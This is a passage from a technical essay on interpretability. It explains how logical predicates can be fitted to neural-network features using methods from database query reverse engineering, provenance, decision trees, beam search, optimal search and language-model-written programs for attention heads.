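| Stop(.) | Stop(.) | Stop(./.) |
| Next(March, 31) | Next(July, 1969) | Next(March/July, 31/1969) |
| Next(31, .) | Next(1969, .) | Next(31/1969, ./.) |
| TwoDigits(31) | – | – |
| – | FourDigits(1969) | – |

Two further facts come from pairing the "Next" facts crosswise, but they add only that some token follows another, which the rest already implies. Replacing the merged tokens with variables, and the firing one with x, gives the query

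Next(y, x) AND Month(y) AND Number(x) AND Next(x, z) AND Stop(z),

or "x is a number between a month name and a full stop". The construction has found "follows a month name" without anyone supplying B as an atom. It has also picked up the full stop, because both sentences happen to end with the date. So does the sentence in row 3, and adding it would change nothing. With a little more context in the table, the query would also require a preposition before the month and a verb before the preposition, as in "ends on March", "born in July" and "resume on October".

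If any conjunctive query fits, the product of the positive examples does, by a result of Ross Willard that ten Cate and colleagues build on. Every query that is true of all the positive examples is at least as general as the product, so if the product is true of a negative example, every such query is too. One can therefore check whether any conjunctive query fits by building only the product and testing it on the negative examples.

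There may be no most general fit. In one of the paper's examples, the only negative is a database of two items with a link in each direction between them. Every round trip in this database has an even number of links, so the query "there is a round trip of three links" is false on it, and therefore fits. "There is a round trip of nine links" also fits, and is more general, because going round a three-link loop three times makes nine. The same step leads to 27 links, then 81, and so on without end. Text contains no such loops, since "comes next" runs in one direction, but containment compares queries on every possible database, including those that no text could produce. Ten Cate and colleagues suggest comparing queries only on a given unlabelled data set, in which case a basis always exists. For a feature, the probing set could serve as that data set.

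A fit is unique when the most specific fit is also most general. For example, two items, a and b, might link to each other, and b might also link to itself. If b is the positive example and a the negative one, then "x has a link to itself" is the only fit. Any condition that doesn't include it is also true of a, because every other variable can stand for b, which has links to and from both a and itself. If b also had a label that a lacked, the label alone would fit too, so unique fits are harder to find with a richer vocabulary.

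### What it costs to find a fit

The paper gives the worst-case complexity of these problems for three languages. A union joins several conjunctive queries with "or". A tree query has one marked variable, and its relations connect the variables without forming a loop. The date query above is a tree query, but the earlier query for a repeated word isn't, because the tokens' order and the word they share both link the same two tokens, which forms a loop.

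| Language | Check a given query | Decide whether any query fits | Build a fit, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive queries | DP-complete | coNExpTime-complete | exponential time |
| Unions of conjunctive queries | DP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| Tree queries | polynomial time | ExpTime-complete | doubly exponential time |

Problems marked ExpTime-complete or coNExpTime-complete certainly have no algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the same of coNP-complete and DP-complete problems, but it has not been proved. Even checking a given query can be hard, because a conjunctive query can encode problems such as whether a graph can be coloured with four colours but not with three.

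The classic database problem, Q(D) = T, is a special case in which all the examples share one database and every row is either positive or negative. *The Complexity of Reverse Engineering Problems for Conjunctive Queries* (Barceló and Romero, 2016) shows that this case is also coNExpTime-complete, like the general problem, and proposes two relaxations that reduce the complexity. As ten Cate and colleagues describe them, one in effect allows unions and the other restricts the search to queries that are close to trees. Together they make the problem tractable.

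Much of the computation comes from the size of the product. If each of n positive examples has k facts of the same kind, the product can have kⁿ of them. A hundred firing tokens with ten "Next" facts each could give 10¹⁰⁰. Many of these facts are usually redundant, but not always. Ten Cate and colleagues construct examples of size polynomial in n for which exactly one query fits, and that query needs at least 2ⁿ variables. In one of their constructions, every basis of most general fits has at least 2^(2ⁿ) members.

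None of this applies to predicates that only combine the columns of a single row. For these, the product reduces to a list of the atoms that hold on every firing row (A, B and "not C" in the running example). One pass over the firing rows finds the list, and a second pass over the other rows checks it. Relations between tokens cause the difficulty, and storing a relation such as "follows a month name" as a precomputed column avoids it.

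Unions are easy to fit because they can copy each firing example into its own query. Such a union fits unless some non-firing example has everything that a firing one has. Ten Cate and colleagues call this "somewhat disappointing" and cite a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fitting union whose length grows more slowly than the data, even when a short one exists.

"Or" is still necessary for some features. Suppose one positive example has properties P and Q and another has P and R, while one negative has only P and another has Q and R. The positives share only P, which also matches the first negative, so no conjunctive query fits. The only union that fits is "P and Q, or P and R". A polysemantic feature is an extreme case, since its firing rows may share only properties that most other rows also have. The rule sets of Friedman and colleagues are also unions.

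### Why the extreme fits generalise badly

When several conjunctive queries fit the same examples, choosing the most specific or a most general one is a poor way to break the tie. Ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) prove in *Extremal Fitting CQs do not Generalize* that no learner is sample-efficient if it always returns the most specific fit, or if it returns a most general fit whenever one exists. They use the standard definition of learning from random examples, in which a hidden query labels examples drawn from some source and the learner returns a query that fits them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned query should disagree with the hidden one on at most a share ε of further examples from the same source. A learner is sample-efficient if the number of examples it needs to achieve this grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the queries and examples.

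The proof for the most specific fit uses a hidden query with a single atom and a large family of positive examples. A path of 20 steps has 184,756 patterns, where a pattern is a way of marking ten of the steps. For each pattern, the family includes an example that contains every pattern except that one. After the learner has seen 1,000 examples, any pattern whose own example hasn't come up is present in all of them, so the most specific query requires it. When that example does come up, it lacks the pattern, and the query rejects it. The hidden query is true of the whole family, so the learner is wrong on every example it hasn't seen, which is over 99% of the family. Longer paths make this worse, because the number of patterns grows exponentially with path length while the size of each example grows only polynomially.

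The construction for the most general fit reverses the previous one. The hidden query requires two labels at every step, and each negative example lacks one particular sequence formed by choosing one label per step. The most general query includes only the requirements needed to exclude the negatives seen so far, so it accepts all the unseen ones. If half the draws are positive and fewer than half of the negatives have been drawn, the error is above 25%.

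These worst cases use examples built to be as misleading as possible, and nobody has shown that a real feature's activations behave like them. But the full stop in the date query is a small instance of the same failure, because a query that requires everything the firing texts share will reject "March 31 is a holiday".

In contrast, the smallest fitting query does generalise from a polynomial number of examples, which is one reason to prefer short predicates. Ten Cate and colleagues also note an exception for plain conjunctions of atoms and negated atoms, where the shortest fits are most general and generalise well. In fact, a standard counting argument covers every fitting conjunction of this kind. With m atoms there are 3^m conjunctions, since each atom appears plain, negated or not at all, and

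(1/ε) · (m ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough, whichever fitting conjunction one picks. For 1,000 atoms, and with ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 22,000 rows. The argument assumes that some conjunction is exactly right and that the rows are independent draws, which neighbouring tokens in a text are not.

### Knowing where each output came from

Giving reasons for the examples also reduces ambiguity. A database can record the provenance of each output row, meaning the source rows that were combined to produce it. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who wants to visit five South American countries, with Bolivia third and Argentina fourth. From a table of eight border crossings, she picks two pairs of end points: Argentina and Brazil, and Peru and Paraguay. Many queries return both pairs, including one that returns the whole table. If she adds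 that the second trip would run from Peru through Colombia, Bolivia and Argentina to Paraguay, the query clearly has to chain four crossings.

The number of queries that remain depends on how detailed the record is. If it includes how often each source row was used, it fixes how many conditions the query has and which tables they refer to. Only the choice of variables and constants is left. A coarser record, called why-provenance, lists the source rows without repeats, and then infinitely many different queries can be consistent with it. Gilad and Moskovitch (2020), in *Towards Inferring Queries from Simple and Partial Provenance Examples*, name the length of the query as a major factor, and in particular how many times it may use the same table. Deutch and Gilad show that the search can nevertheless stop at a fixed length. If any query is consistent, there is one with at most

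k + r(n − 1)

conditions, where k is the number of output columns, r the number of different tables in the provenance, and n the number of source rows in the longest explanation. For the traveller this comes to 2 + 1 × 3 = 5, and the query she has in mind needs four.

*Consistent* queries like these must return the examples but may also return other rows, so there are no negative examples. This requirement is weaker than fitting, but the results are still good. In a study with a film database, users completed 111 of 120 tasks, giving at most four examples each. The system recovered the intended query in 98 of the 111 and a narrower one in the other 13. In some of those 13, all the actors the user gave as examples were men, so the query included "male" as a condition.

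Deutch and Gilad also tested eleven more complex queries. In the worst of three runs, ten of them needed between 2 and 19 examples. With fewer examples, the usual mistake was an extra constant or an extra requirement that two columns match. The remaining query needed 234 examples because two status columns, each with two possible values, were equal in the vast majority of cases, and only a rare row where they differed could show that the query didn't require them to match. This is a mild form of the problem of co-occurring atoms, since more data eventually resolves it. A later paper, *Reverse-engineering conjunctive queries from provenance examples* (2019), also reports that a few examples are generally enough in practice, although in theory many queries, sometimes infinitely many, remain consistent with them.

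The ambiguity can be useful for privacy. *On Optimizing the Trade-off between Privacy and Utility in Data Provenance* (2021) considers a company that wants to share provenance without revealing its query, so it replaces some source rows with broader categories. In the paper's example, the query finds people who like dancing and music. After two source rows are replaced with "Facebook" and "LinkedIn", 14 queries are consistent with the record. Only three of these connect all their conditions to each other, and only two of the three can't be narrowed further. One is the true query, and the other has trips in place of dancing. The count therefore depends heavily on which kinds of query are included. Replacing a single row in a different way left only one query that met both criteria.

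For a feature, the equivalent of provenance would be a record of which parts of the text, or which earlier activations, made it fire on a given token. If the record for "March **31**" pointed to "March", that would favour "A and B" over "A and not C". This is only a proposal, and it would be hard to carry out because nearly every earlier activation in a network contributes something. Researchers have to estimate which contributions matter, whereas a database derives provenance exactly from the query.

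Estimates of a neuron's effect depend on the method. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. By that test, the 12 neurons contributed to the answer. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular city.

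A second experiment suggests that a feature's provenance may not be unique either. Yavuz used questions that need two steps. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is Scar, but answering it requires first working out that the main character is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" made three small models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it on their own. Why-provenance can represent this because it can list several derivations of one result. These experiments are a reason for caution about the method, but they test which neurons produce an answer, not which condition describes a feature, so they don't show how many predicates fit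 the same outputs.

### What can be claimed when several predicates fit

The safest claims concern the rows on which all the fits agree. Every fit accepts a token if the most specific fit accepts it, and every fit rejects a token if all the most general fits reject it. In the running example, all three conjunctions reject "sales" in `title = "March sales"`, but they disagree about the twelve eggs and "March 31" in a code comment. A researcher could therefore report that the feature fires only on numbers, if its condition is a conjunction of these atoms. Four of the eight Boolean functions are true of "sales", so the claim fails if "or" is allowed. A researcher making this kind of claim has to state the candidate language as well as the data.

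Two functions of the same atoms that both fit the table can differ only on combinations of atom values that the table lacks, so they disagree on at most the share of text with unseen combinations. If the rows are a random sample, the Good-Turing estimate of that share is the number of combinations that occur exactly once divided by the number of rows. When the estimate is small, all the fits make nearly the same predictions on similar text. The estimate doesn't carry over to text from a different source. It also assumes exact labels, and with noisy activations more predicates are acceptable.

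Whether a predicate that fits the outputs is enough depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position, on which an explanation only has to let people predict or manipulate the model, so several explanations can be acceptable at once. They argue that the criteria have to be stricter if uniqueness matters, for example because it gives a sense of understanding. Any of the fitted predicates can be used to predict activations on text like the probing set. The statement "this feature detects dates" claims more, because it implies that the feature does not activate on "12 eggs", which no row in the table tests.

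When several predicates fit the same outputs, it makes sense to report them along with an input on which they differ. Abramovitz, Deutch and Gilad take a similar approach for databases in *Interactive inference of SPARQL queries using provenance*, where they use provenance to show people how the candidate queries differ and ask for their feedback. For a feature, running the model can replace that feedback. For example, running it on "She bought 12 eggs" would decide between "A and B" and "A and not C".

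## Searching for a short predicate that fits

When many predicates fit the same outputs, most search methods look for a short one. Short predicates are easier to read. There are also relatively few of them, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit by luck.

### How many rows are enough

Suppose a researcher fixes a candidate language of |H| predicates before looking at any activations. Take one predicate that disagrees with the feature on more than a share ε of all rows. The probability that it agrees on m independent random rows is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such predicates, so the probability that any of them fits all m rows is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

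m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many rows, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every fitting predicate has an error of at most ε on further rows from the same source. The earlier bound for conjunctions is the special case where |H| is 3 to the power of the number of atoms.

The largest vocabulary that La Rosa and Gilpin use has 1,198 concepts, joined by three connectives. With δ at 5%, the bound gives these numbers:

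| Longest formula allowed | Number of formulas | Rows for ε = 0.05 | Rows for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 concept | 1,198 | 200 | 101,000 |
| 2 concepts | 4.3 million | 370 | 183,000 |
| 3 concepts | 15 billion | 530 | 265,000 |

Allowing one more concept multiplies the number of formulas by about 3,600, but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it increases by only about 160 rows at ε = 0.05.

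An error of 5% would be useless for most sparse features, though. If a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, a predicate that is never true has an error of only 0.1%, so ε must be far below the firing rate. If the feature fires on a share p of rows, an error of at most ε guarantees an IoU of at least 1 − ε/p. Here ε = 0.0001 guarantees an IoU of at least 0.9, but it requires about 265,000 rows, and the feature will fire on only about 265 of them.

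Sampling equal numbers of firing and non-firing rows saves effort, but the guarantee then applies only to that artificial mixture. An error of 5% on the mixture could mean that the predicate accepts 10% of non-firing rows. In ordinary text, these false positives would outnumber the firing rows by about 100 to 1, so the precision would be about 1%.

The bound depends on the number of candidate predicates, not their length. Any 15 billion predicates would get the same guarantee, even if each were a page long, as long as someone had listed them in advance. Length also depends on the vocabulary. "Follows a month name" is one atom in the running example, but it would take twelve words and several "or"s in a poorer vocabulary. A researcher who adds atoms after seeing which rows fire can make almost any predicate short, so the guarantee holds only if the vocabulary was fixed beforehand.

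### Why the shortest fit is hard to find

In the running example, the most specific conjunction that fits is "A and B and not C" (a number, after a month name, not in code). To shorten it, one can look at which non-firing rows each part rules out:

- A rules out rows 6, 7 and 8;
- B rules out rows 4, 5, 7 and 8;
- "not C" rules out rows 4, 5 and 8.

The shortest fit is the smallest selection of atoms that rules out all of rows 4 to 8. "A and B" and "A and not C" both do this, but "B and not C" does not rule out row 6. Finding the smallest selection is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always finds it. A greedy method, which keeps adding the atom that rules out the most remaining rows, needs at most 1 + ln n times the minimum number of atoms, where n is the number of non-firing rows. This guarantee is loose, since for 1,000 rows it allows nearly eight times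 the minimum.

Tran and colleagues prove a related result for database queries that select rows by comparing columns with constants. Finding the query with the fewest uses of "and", "or" and "not" is unlikely to be possible in polynomial time, because a fast method would also find the smallest circuit for a given truth table. Practical systems therefore restrict the language, accept a result that may not be the shortest, or risk a very long search.

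### Growing a decision tree

Tran and colleagues' own system, TALOS, accepts results that may not be the shortest. It grows a decision tree one split at a time. To choose a split, it uses the Gini index, which measures how mixed a group of rows is:

Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of positive rows. The index is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The score of a split is the average index of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes.

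On the eight rows of the running example, a split on A scores 0.30, a split on B 0.19 and a split on C 0.30. The tree starts with B because it has the lowest score. The feature fires on none of the four rows without B, so that group needs no further split. In the other group, rows 1, 2, 3 and 6, a split on A separates the firing rows from the rest perfectly. The path to the firing rows is "B and A". When a tree has several positive groups, TALOS joins their paths with "or". It never revisits an earlier split, so a poor first choice can make the final condition longer than necessary.

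In a database, TALOS also has to choose which tables to join. It starts with the smallest set of tables that contains the output columns and gradually adds related ones. Joining tables complicates the labels. A baseball player with one row in the master table may have several in the joined table, one for each season, and a query returns the player if *at least one* of these rows meets its condition.

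In an example from Tran and colleagues, the output consists of two players, B and E. Player B has seasons with 73 and 40 home runs, and player E has one season with 60. If all three rows count as positive, the resulting tree gives the predicate "stint 1, or a later stint with more than 50 home runs". If B's 40-home-run season counts as negative, "more than 50 home runs" is enough. TALOS decides such labels while growing the tree, checking only five ways of labelling for each possible split. On three test queries, its trees had an average of 5 to 19 nodes. When the labels were fixed in advance, the trees had about 3,000 to 9,400 nodes.

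The original query in the example selected players who bat and throw right-handed. "More than 50 home runs" is shorter, but it fits only by coincidence in a joined table of seven rows. Leaving the labels open makes it easier to find short predicates that fit, including ones that fit by accident.

The same difficulty arises for features when a record gives only the highest activation in a passage, because the researcher knows that the feature fired somewhere but not on which token. Labelling every token as firing would force the predicate to cover irrelevant words. TALOS's method could instead let the search choose which tokens to label as firing. Applying the method to features is only a proposal, and it would need many passages to limit accidental fits.

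TALOS ranks its results partly by minimum description length, which adds the length of the tree's description to the length of a list of its errors. An extra condition is then worthwhile only if it shortens the list of errors by more than it lengthens the description. This idea applies directly to predicates for features, although how many errors a condition must remove to justify its inclusion is a choice. On a database with about 89,000 batting records, TALOS took about 1.2 seconds for each query it found. *Relational Query Synthesis ⋈ Decision Tree Learning* (Naik, Thakkar and colleagues, 2023) reports that its system, Libra, solved 1,361 of 1,475 test problems, in 59 seconds on average.

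### Rejecting candidates before running them in full

Other systems generate complete candidate queries and test each one. Running a single candidate on a large database can be slow, and much of the research is about avoiding that. QREF, the system in Li and Chan's *Efficient Query Reverse Engineering using Table Fragments*, runs its fastest tests first. It checks whether the values in each output column occur in some column of the database. If they do, it draws a few random rows from the output and checks whether the candidate can produce them. It runs a candidate on the whole database only if the candidate passes these tests.

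The earlier *FastQRE* (Lakshmanan, Kalashnikov and Srivastava, 2018) also tries to avoid running queries that need a lot of computation. As Li and Chan describe it, FastQRE ranks candidate queries using the database's own estimates of how much work they will take to run. It considers a narrower class of queries, which excludes those that use a table only to filter rows, and filtering rows is much of what a predicate does.

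QREF also divides each table into fragments in advance, so that all rows in a fragment behave the same way under a set of basic conditions. It can then test a condition once per fragment instead of once per row. On 18 of 22 benchmark queries, it generated only one candidate before finding the answer. Where both QREF and an older system called STAR finished, QREF was 120 times faster on average, not counting its preparation time of just under a minute.

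Both tricks should work for features. A wrong predicate with recall r passes a test on s random firing rows with probability rˢ, so ten rows eliminate all but about one in a thousand predicates with a recall of 0.5. A few near misses can then eliminate many of the predicates that are too broad. This test is safe only when searching for an exact fit, where one wrong row is enough to reject a candidate. If the activations are noisy, a good predicate may fail on one of the ten rows.

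A group of rows with the same atom values is the counterpart of a fragment. The running example has eight rows but only five groups. Every Boolean predicate has the same value for all rows in a group, so it is enough to store the number of firing and non-firing rows in each group. With 20 atoms, there are at most about a million groups, even in a table of 26 million tokens. With 1,000 atoms, nearly every token may be in its own group, so grouping no longer saves space.

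QREF can also recover queries that require something to be missing from another table, such as "customers who have not placed any orders". Li and Chan believe it was the first system to do this. The absence rules that Friedman and colleagues found in language models have a similar form, since a feature may fire unless a certain word appears earlier.

### Trying the smallest queries first

If a system tries every query in order of size, the first one that fits is a shortest one. *SQUARES* (Orvalho, Terra-Neves et al., 2020) searches a small language of table operations, such as joining tables, filtering rows and counting. A constraint solver generates programs that obey the rules of the language, and a second component runs each one on the example and compares the output with the expected one.

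SQUARES lets the user narrow the search with hints. In one demonstration, a user wants to know how many junior students are taking a class with Professor Snape. She supplies four tables, the expected answer, the constants "JR" and "Snape", and the relevant columns, and specifies that the query should count something. Within a few seconds, SQUARES returns a query that joins all four tables. Without the constants, it would have to consider every value in the tables as a possible filter.

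On textbook exercises, SQUARES and the existing system Scythe each solved 19 of 28 problems. On real queries over tables with millions of entries, SQUARES solved all 20 and Scythe solved 2. Orvalho and colleagues attribute this to their search, which, unlike Scythe's, does not depend on the size of the tables. Program size matters much more. The usual encoding of candidates is one large tree that grows exponentially with the number of operations. In a master's thesis also titled *SQUARES*, Orvalho gives each line of the program its own small tree and finds longer programs as a result.

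For a feature, the hints would be a handful of atoms that someone considers likely after reading a few examples. With 20 atoms and three connectives, a computer can try all of the roughly 63,000 formulas of up to three atoms. This search finds the shortest formula that fits, using only the atoms that the person thought of.

Another option is to try the most promising candidates first. PALEO (Panev, 2019), a system that recovers queries from ranked lists such as a top ten, uses samples and summary statistics to do this. Its input is much like the lists of strongest examples that interpretability researchers collect, but it searches for a query that puts rows in the right order, whereas a predicate only separates firing rows from the rest.

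### Beam search for neurons

Research on neurons began with very small searches. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, labeled each neuron in an image network with the single concept that had the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas extended this to Boolean formulas, which they called compositional explanations. They could not try every formula, because testing 15 billion formulas at five milliseconds each would take nearly two and a half years for a single neuron.

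They instead used beam search, which scores all single concepts and keeps the best few. It then extends each of these with every other concept and every connective, scores the results, and again keeps the best few. In La Rosa and Gilpin's tests with 1,198 concepts, a search with a beam of five scored about 54,000 formulas per neuron, or one in every 290,000 possible formulas.

A beam search can miss a perfect formula if its parts score poorly on their own. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 100 tokens that are both capitalised and inside a quotation. If each of those two atoms is true of 10,000 tokens, each has an IoU of 0.01. Suppose also that five rare words each account for 10 of the firing tokens and occur nowhere else, so each has an IoU of 0.1. The five words fill the beam, so the search never tries "capitalised and inside a quotation", which has an IoU of 1. It ends with "word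 1 or word 2 or word 3", which has an IoU of 0.3.

### Proving that a formula is the best

To find out how often this happens, one needs to know the true optimum. La Rosa and Gilpin find it by calculating limits on a formula's IoU from simple counts, without comparing the formula with the neuron pixel by pixel. Call a location a hit if both the formula and the neuron are on there, and an extra if only the formula is. Then

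IoU = hits / (firing locations + extras).

Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations. Concept P is present at 60 of them (hits) and at 40 other locations (extras), so its IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. Concept Q has 30 hits and 20 extras. "P or Q" has between 60 hits, if P's hits include all of Q's, and 90, if they include none. Similarly, it has between 40 and 60 extras. Its IoU is therefore between 60/160 (0.38) and 90/140 (0.64). "P and Q" has at most 30 hits, so its IoU is at most 30/100. P alone scores higher, so there is no need to evaluate "P and Q" as a final answer.

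A longer formula that starts with "P and Q" might still be good, so the method also needs an upper limit on the score of any formula that extends a partial one. It assumes that the next concept has the most hits and the fewest extras of any in the vocabulary, even if no single concept has both. If those numbers are 60 and 5, the limit for adding one concept to "P and Q" with "or" is (30 + 60) / (100 + 5), about 0.86. This is far too optimistic, but it is safe because the true value can't be higher.

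The search keeps a list of partial formulas, ordered by upper limit. It takes the most promising one and recalculates its limits more precisely, image by image. If the formula still looks promising, the search extends it or computes its exact IoU. Whenever a formula is guaranteed a higher score than any before it, the search deletes every entry whose upper limit is below that score. Once the list is empty, no formula in the language can beat the best one found.

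Some counts are exact from the start. At a location with only one concept, "and" with a second concept always gives 0, and "or" always keeps what was there. Hits and extras at such locations follow by addition. If concepts never overlap, this covers all the locations. The number of concepts and the amount of overlap therefore make a large difference to the running time, as these averages over 50 neurons from one network show:

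| Concepts | Overlap between concepts | Optimal search, seconds per neuron | Original beam search | Beam search guided by the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| 847 | none | 91 | 450 | 12 |
| 1,198 | frequent | 5,768 | 5,929 | 123 |

In the hardest setting, the optimal search computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron, but it estimated limits on the IoU of about 100 million. It took about as long as the original beam search, which isn't guaranteed to find the best formula. At 5,768 seconds per feature, one machine would need 24 years to process a set of 131,000 features.

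### What the optimum revealed

With overlapping concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, all image networks. Most of the better formulas used different concepts from beam search's, often with "and" or "and not", as in the capitalised-words example. Sometimes only the grouping differed. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040.

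The gains were small. Among neurons for which the two methods disagreed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. Even the best possible formula overlapped very little with where these neurons fired. Since the search is exhaustive, the overlap can't be low because the search missed a better formula. The vocabulary may lack the right concept, the formulas may be too short, or the neuron may not follow any condition of this kind. A low score from beam search could have any of these causes, or the search could have missed a better formula.

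For some neurons, the two methods returned different formulas with the same IoU. One pair was

- "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", from beam search;
- "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", from the optimal search.

No picture in the data set shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas are instance-equivalent, meaning they give the same result on every picture in the set. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first suggests that the neuron doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms, which the data can't confirm. But the second implies that the neuron does respond to them, which the data can't confirm either. The formulas are also equally long, so neither a preference for shorter formulas nor a better search can decide between them, but testing the neuron on a picture of a ball pit in a dining room could.

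La Rosa and Gilpin also report that their method slows down when no formula matches a neuron well, because thousands of candidates then have similar limits and the search can delete very few of them. They suggest running beam search first and looking for the optimum only if the result is reasonably good. This saves time, but it leaves out the proof of optimality for low scores, where it is most needed.

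Text is difficult for a different reason. The method gets its exact counts from locations with a single concept, but one token can be a noun, capitalised, plural and inside a quotation at once. La Rosa and Gilpin say that Mu and Andreas's sentence data has very few single-concept locations, and they leave language models for future work. The calculation uses only columns of zeros and ones, not shapes or positions, so it could in principle be used on tokens. The guided beam search is probably more practical for text. It took under half a minute per neuron in the setting with 847 concepts, even with formulas of up to 20 concepts.

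### Searching through a class hierarchy

A hierarchy of classes can also shorten a predicate. If a neuron fires on pictures labelled "cat" or "heron" but not on those labelled "oak" or "car", the class "animal" can replace "cat or heron".

Hitzler's group looks for such classes using a method called concept induction. To explain a hidden neuron in an image network, Abhilekha Dalal, Hitzler and colleagues search a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. Their negative examples include images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

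The hierarchy lets a search skip many candidates. "Living thing" covers both the cat and the heron, but also the oak, so a search that moves from general to specific classes goes on to "animal" and "plant". "Plant" covers neither of the firing pictures, so the search can skip every class below it. "Animal" fits, and "bird" is too narrow because it misses the cat. The same logic applies to conjunctions, since adding an atom with "and" can only remove rows. If a conjunction misses a firing row, so does every longer conjunction that contains it, and a search for an exact fit can discard them all. This applies to both database queries and neurons, but it doesn't hold for formulas with "or", because adding an alternative can cover a row that the formula missed.

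A general class is a stronger claim than a list of labels. "Animal" implies that the neuron also fires on beetles and jellyfish, which may not occur in the data. Two million classes also allow more accidental fits than 1,198 concepts, although the sample bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For single classes at ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 350 rows with two million classes and about 200 with 1,198 concepts.

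### Letting unseen combinations take either value

Circuit designers have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s. They start from a truth table and look for the smallest circuit that implements it. If some input combinations never occur, the circuit may output anything for them, and designers call these entries "don't-cares".

In the running example, three combinations of atom values never occur. If these had to count as not firing, the shortest predicate would be "A and B and not C". If they may count as either, a designer can treat numbers after month names in code as firing and get "A and B", or treat the twelve eggs as firing and get "A and not C". The Quine–McCluskey method, a standard procedure, first lists every conjunction that can't lose an atom without covering a row that should be off, then picks the smallest set of them that covers all the firing rows. Here the list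 contains both shorter predicates, and either is enough.

Choosing values for the free entries makes the predicate short, but no evidence supports those values. The list of free entries would be easy to publish with the predicate.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, apply this idea to whole language networks. They replace every layer of a trained network with predicates and rules, working from the output back to the input. Each replacement is a truth table that they observe on training data, with unseen combinations left free. They also ignore distinctions that no later layer uses, which removes more constraints. Tables with a few hundred entries are small enough to minimise exactly. The largest are too wide and noisy for that, so Li and colleagues fit short "if … then" rules that tolerate some errors.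 They cite a standard result, related to the sample bound above, that shorter rules have a tighter guarantee on unseen tokens.

In the main test, a small language model sorts tweets into four emotions with 74.7% accuracy. The circuit version of this model reaches 67.7% when it chooses the relevant words by comparing numerical scores. When it also uses logical rules for this choice, accuracy drops to 56.4%, below the 64.0% of a model that only counts words. Errors also build up across layers. Over five tasks, the circuit version of a second network, BERT, agrees with the original on 92% of inputs with one layer converted and on 76% with all six converted.

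These circuits replace a network, whereas a predicate for a feature has to describe something already in the network. Li and colleagues fitted theirs only to training examples that the network classified correctly, because copying its mistakes lowered accuracy, but an explanation should include those mistakes. Each rule is short, but the rules together are not always easy to read. For one tweet of a few words, 61 predicates held in the final step. One of them holds when the network attends to a word with a certain code, and readers can only guess what the code means from the words that share it, such as "cry", "bad" and "lack".

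### Longer predicates and larger vocabularies

As the number of candidate formulas grows, the computing time needed to search them grows much faster than the data needed. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 basic atoms for the current token and each of the nine tokens before it. This gives 10,000 columns, and with three connectives there are about 8 × 10²¹ formulas of up to five atoms. That is about 500 billion times as many candidates as in a set of 15 billion formulas, but the sample bound only doubles.

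These columns cover only fixed distances. If a condition can relate a token to any earlier one, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to consider, and the search has to choose both the conditions and the tokens they apply to. The database systems limit the search by joining tables only along links declared in advance. For text, the search could follow only the grammatical links from a parser. This would leave far fewer pairs, but it might miss features that depend on other relations.

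## Having a language model write candidate programs

A systematic search needs someone to list the atoms beforehand, and it becomes very slow once conditions can relate one token to another. A language model avoids both problems. It reads examples of what a component does and writes a program that might reproduce that behavior. The program is then scored on recorded activations, so a bad guess does little harm because it scores low and is discarded. However, the language model tries only a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so a much better one may exist.

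The main test of this approach used attention heads, and their output differs from a feature's in ways that affect the results.

### From attention weights to Python

For a text of n tokens, the weights that an attention head gives to pairs of tokens form an n × n table, in which each row adds up to 1. Hayes and colleagues looked for Python functions that produce the same table from the text alone. They covered every head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, the largest of which has about three billion parameters. For each head, the procedure was as follows:

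1. Run the model on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple language, and record the weights.
2. Keep the strongest 2.5% of the weights and list them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that predicts the table for any sentence.
4. Run the function and score it against the real weights. A function that doesn't run scores zero.
5. Show Claude the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version scores higher on sentences held back for this purpose.

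The prompt suggests patterns to look for, such as attention to the previous token, to the first token or to the main word of a phrase. One of the simplest possible programs sends all attention to the first token:

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    weights = np.zeros((n, n))
    weights[:, 0] = 1
    return weights
```

Other programs rely on grammar. *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, describes a program that links each word to its neighbours in the sentence's parse tree. When no single program fits well, they combine several in a weighted sum.

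The final library has one program for each of the 1,664 heads. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates in total, which cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

### What the scores mean

The score is a version of IoU for numbers instead of sets:

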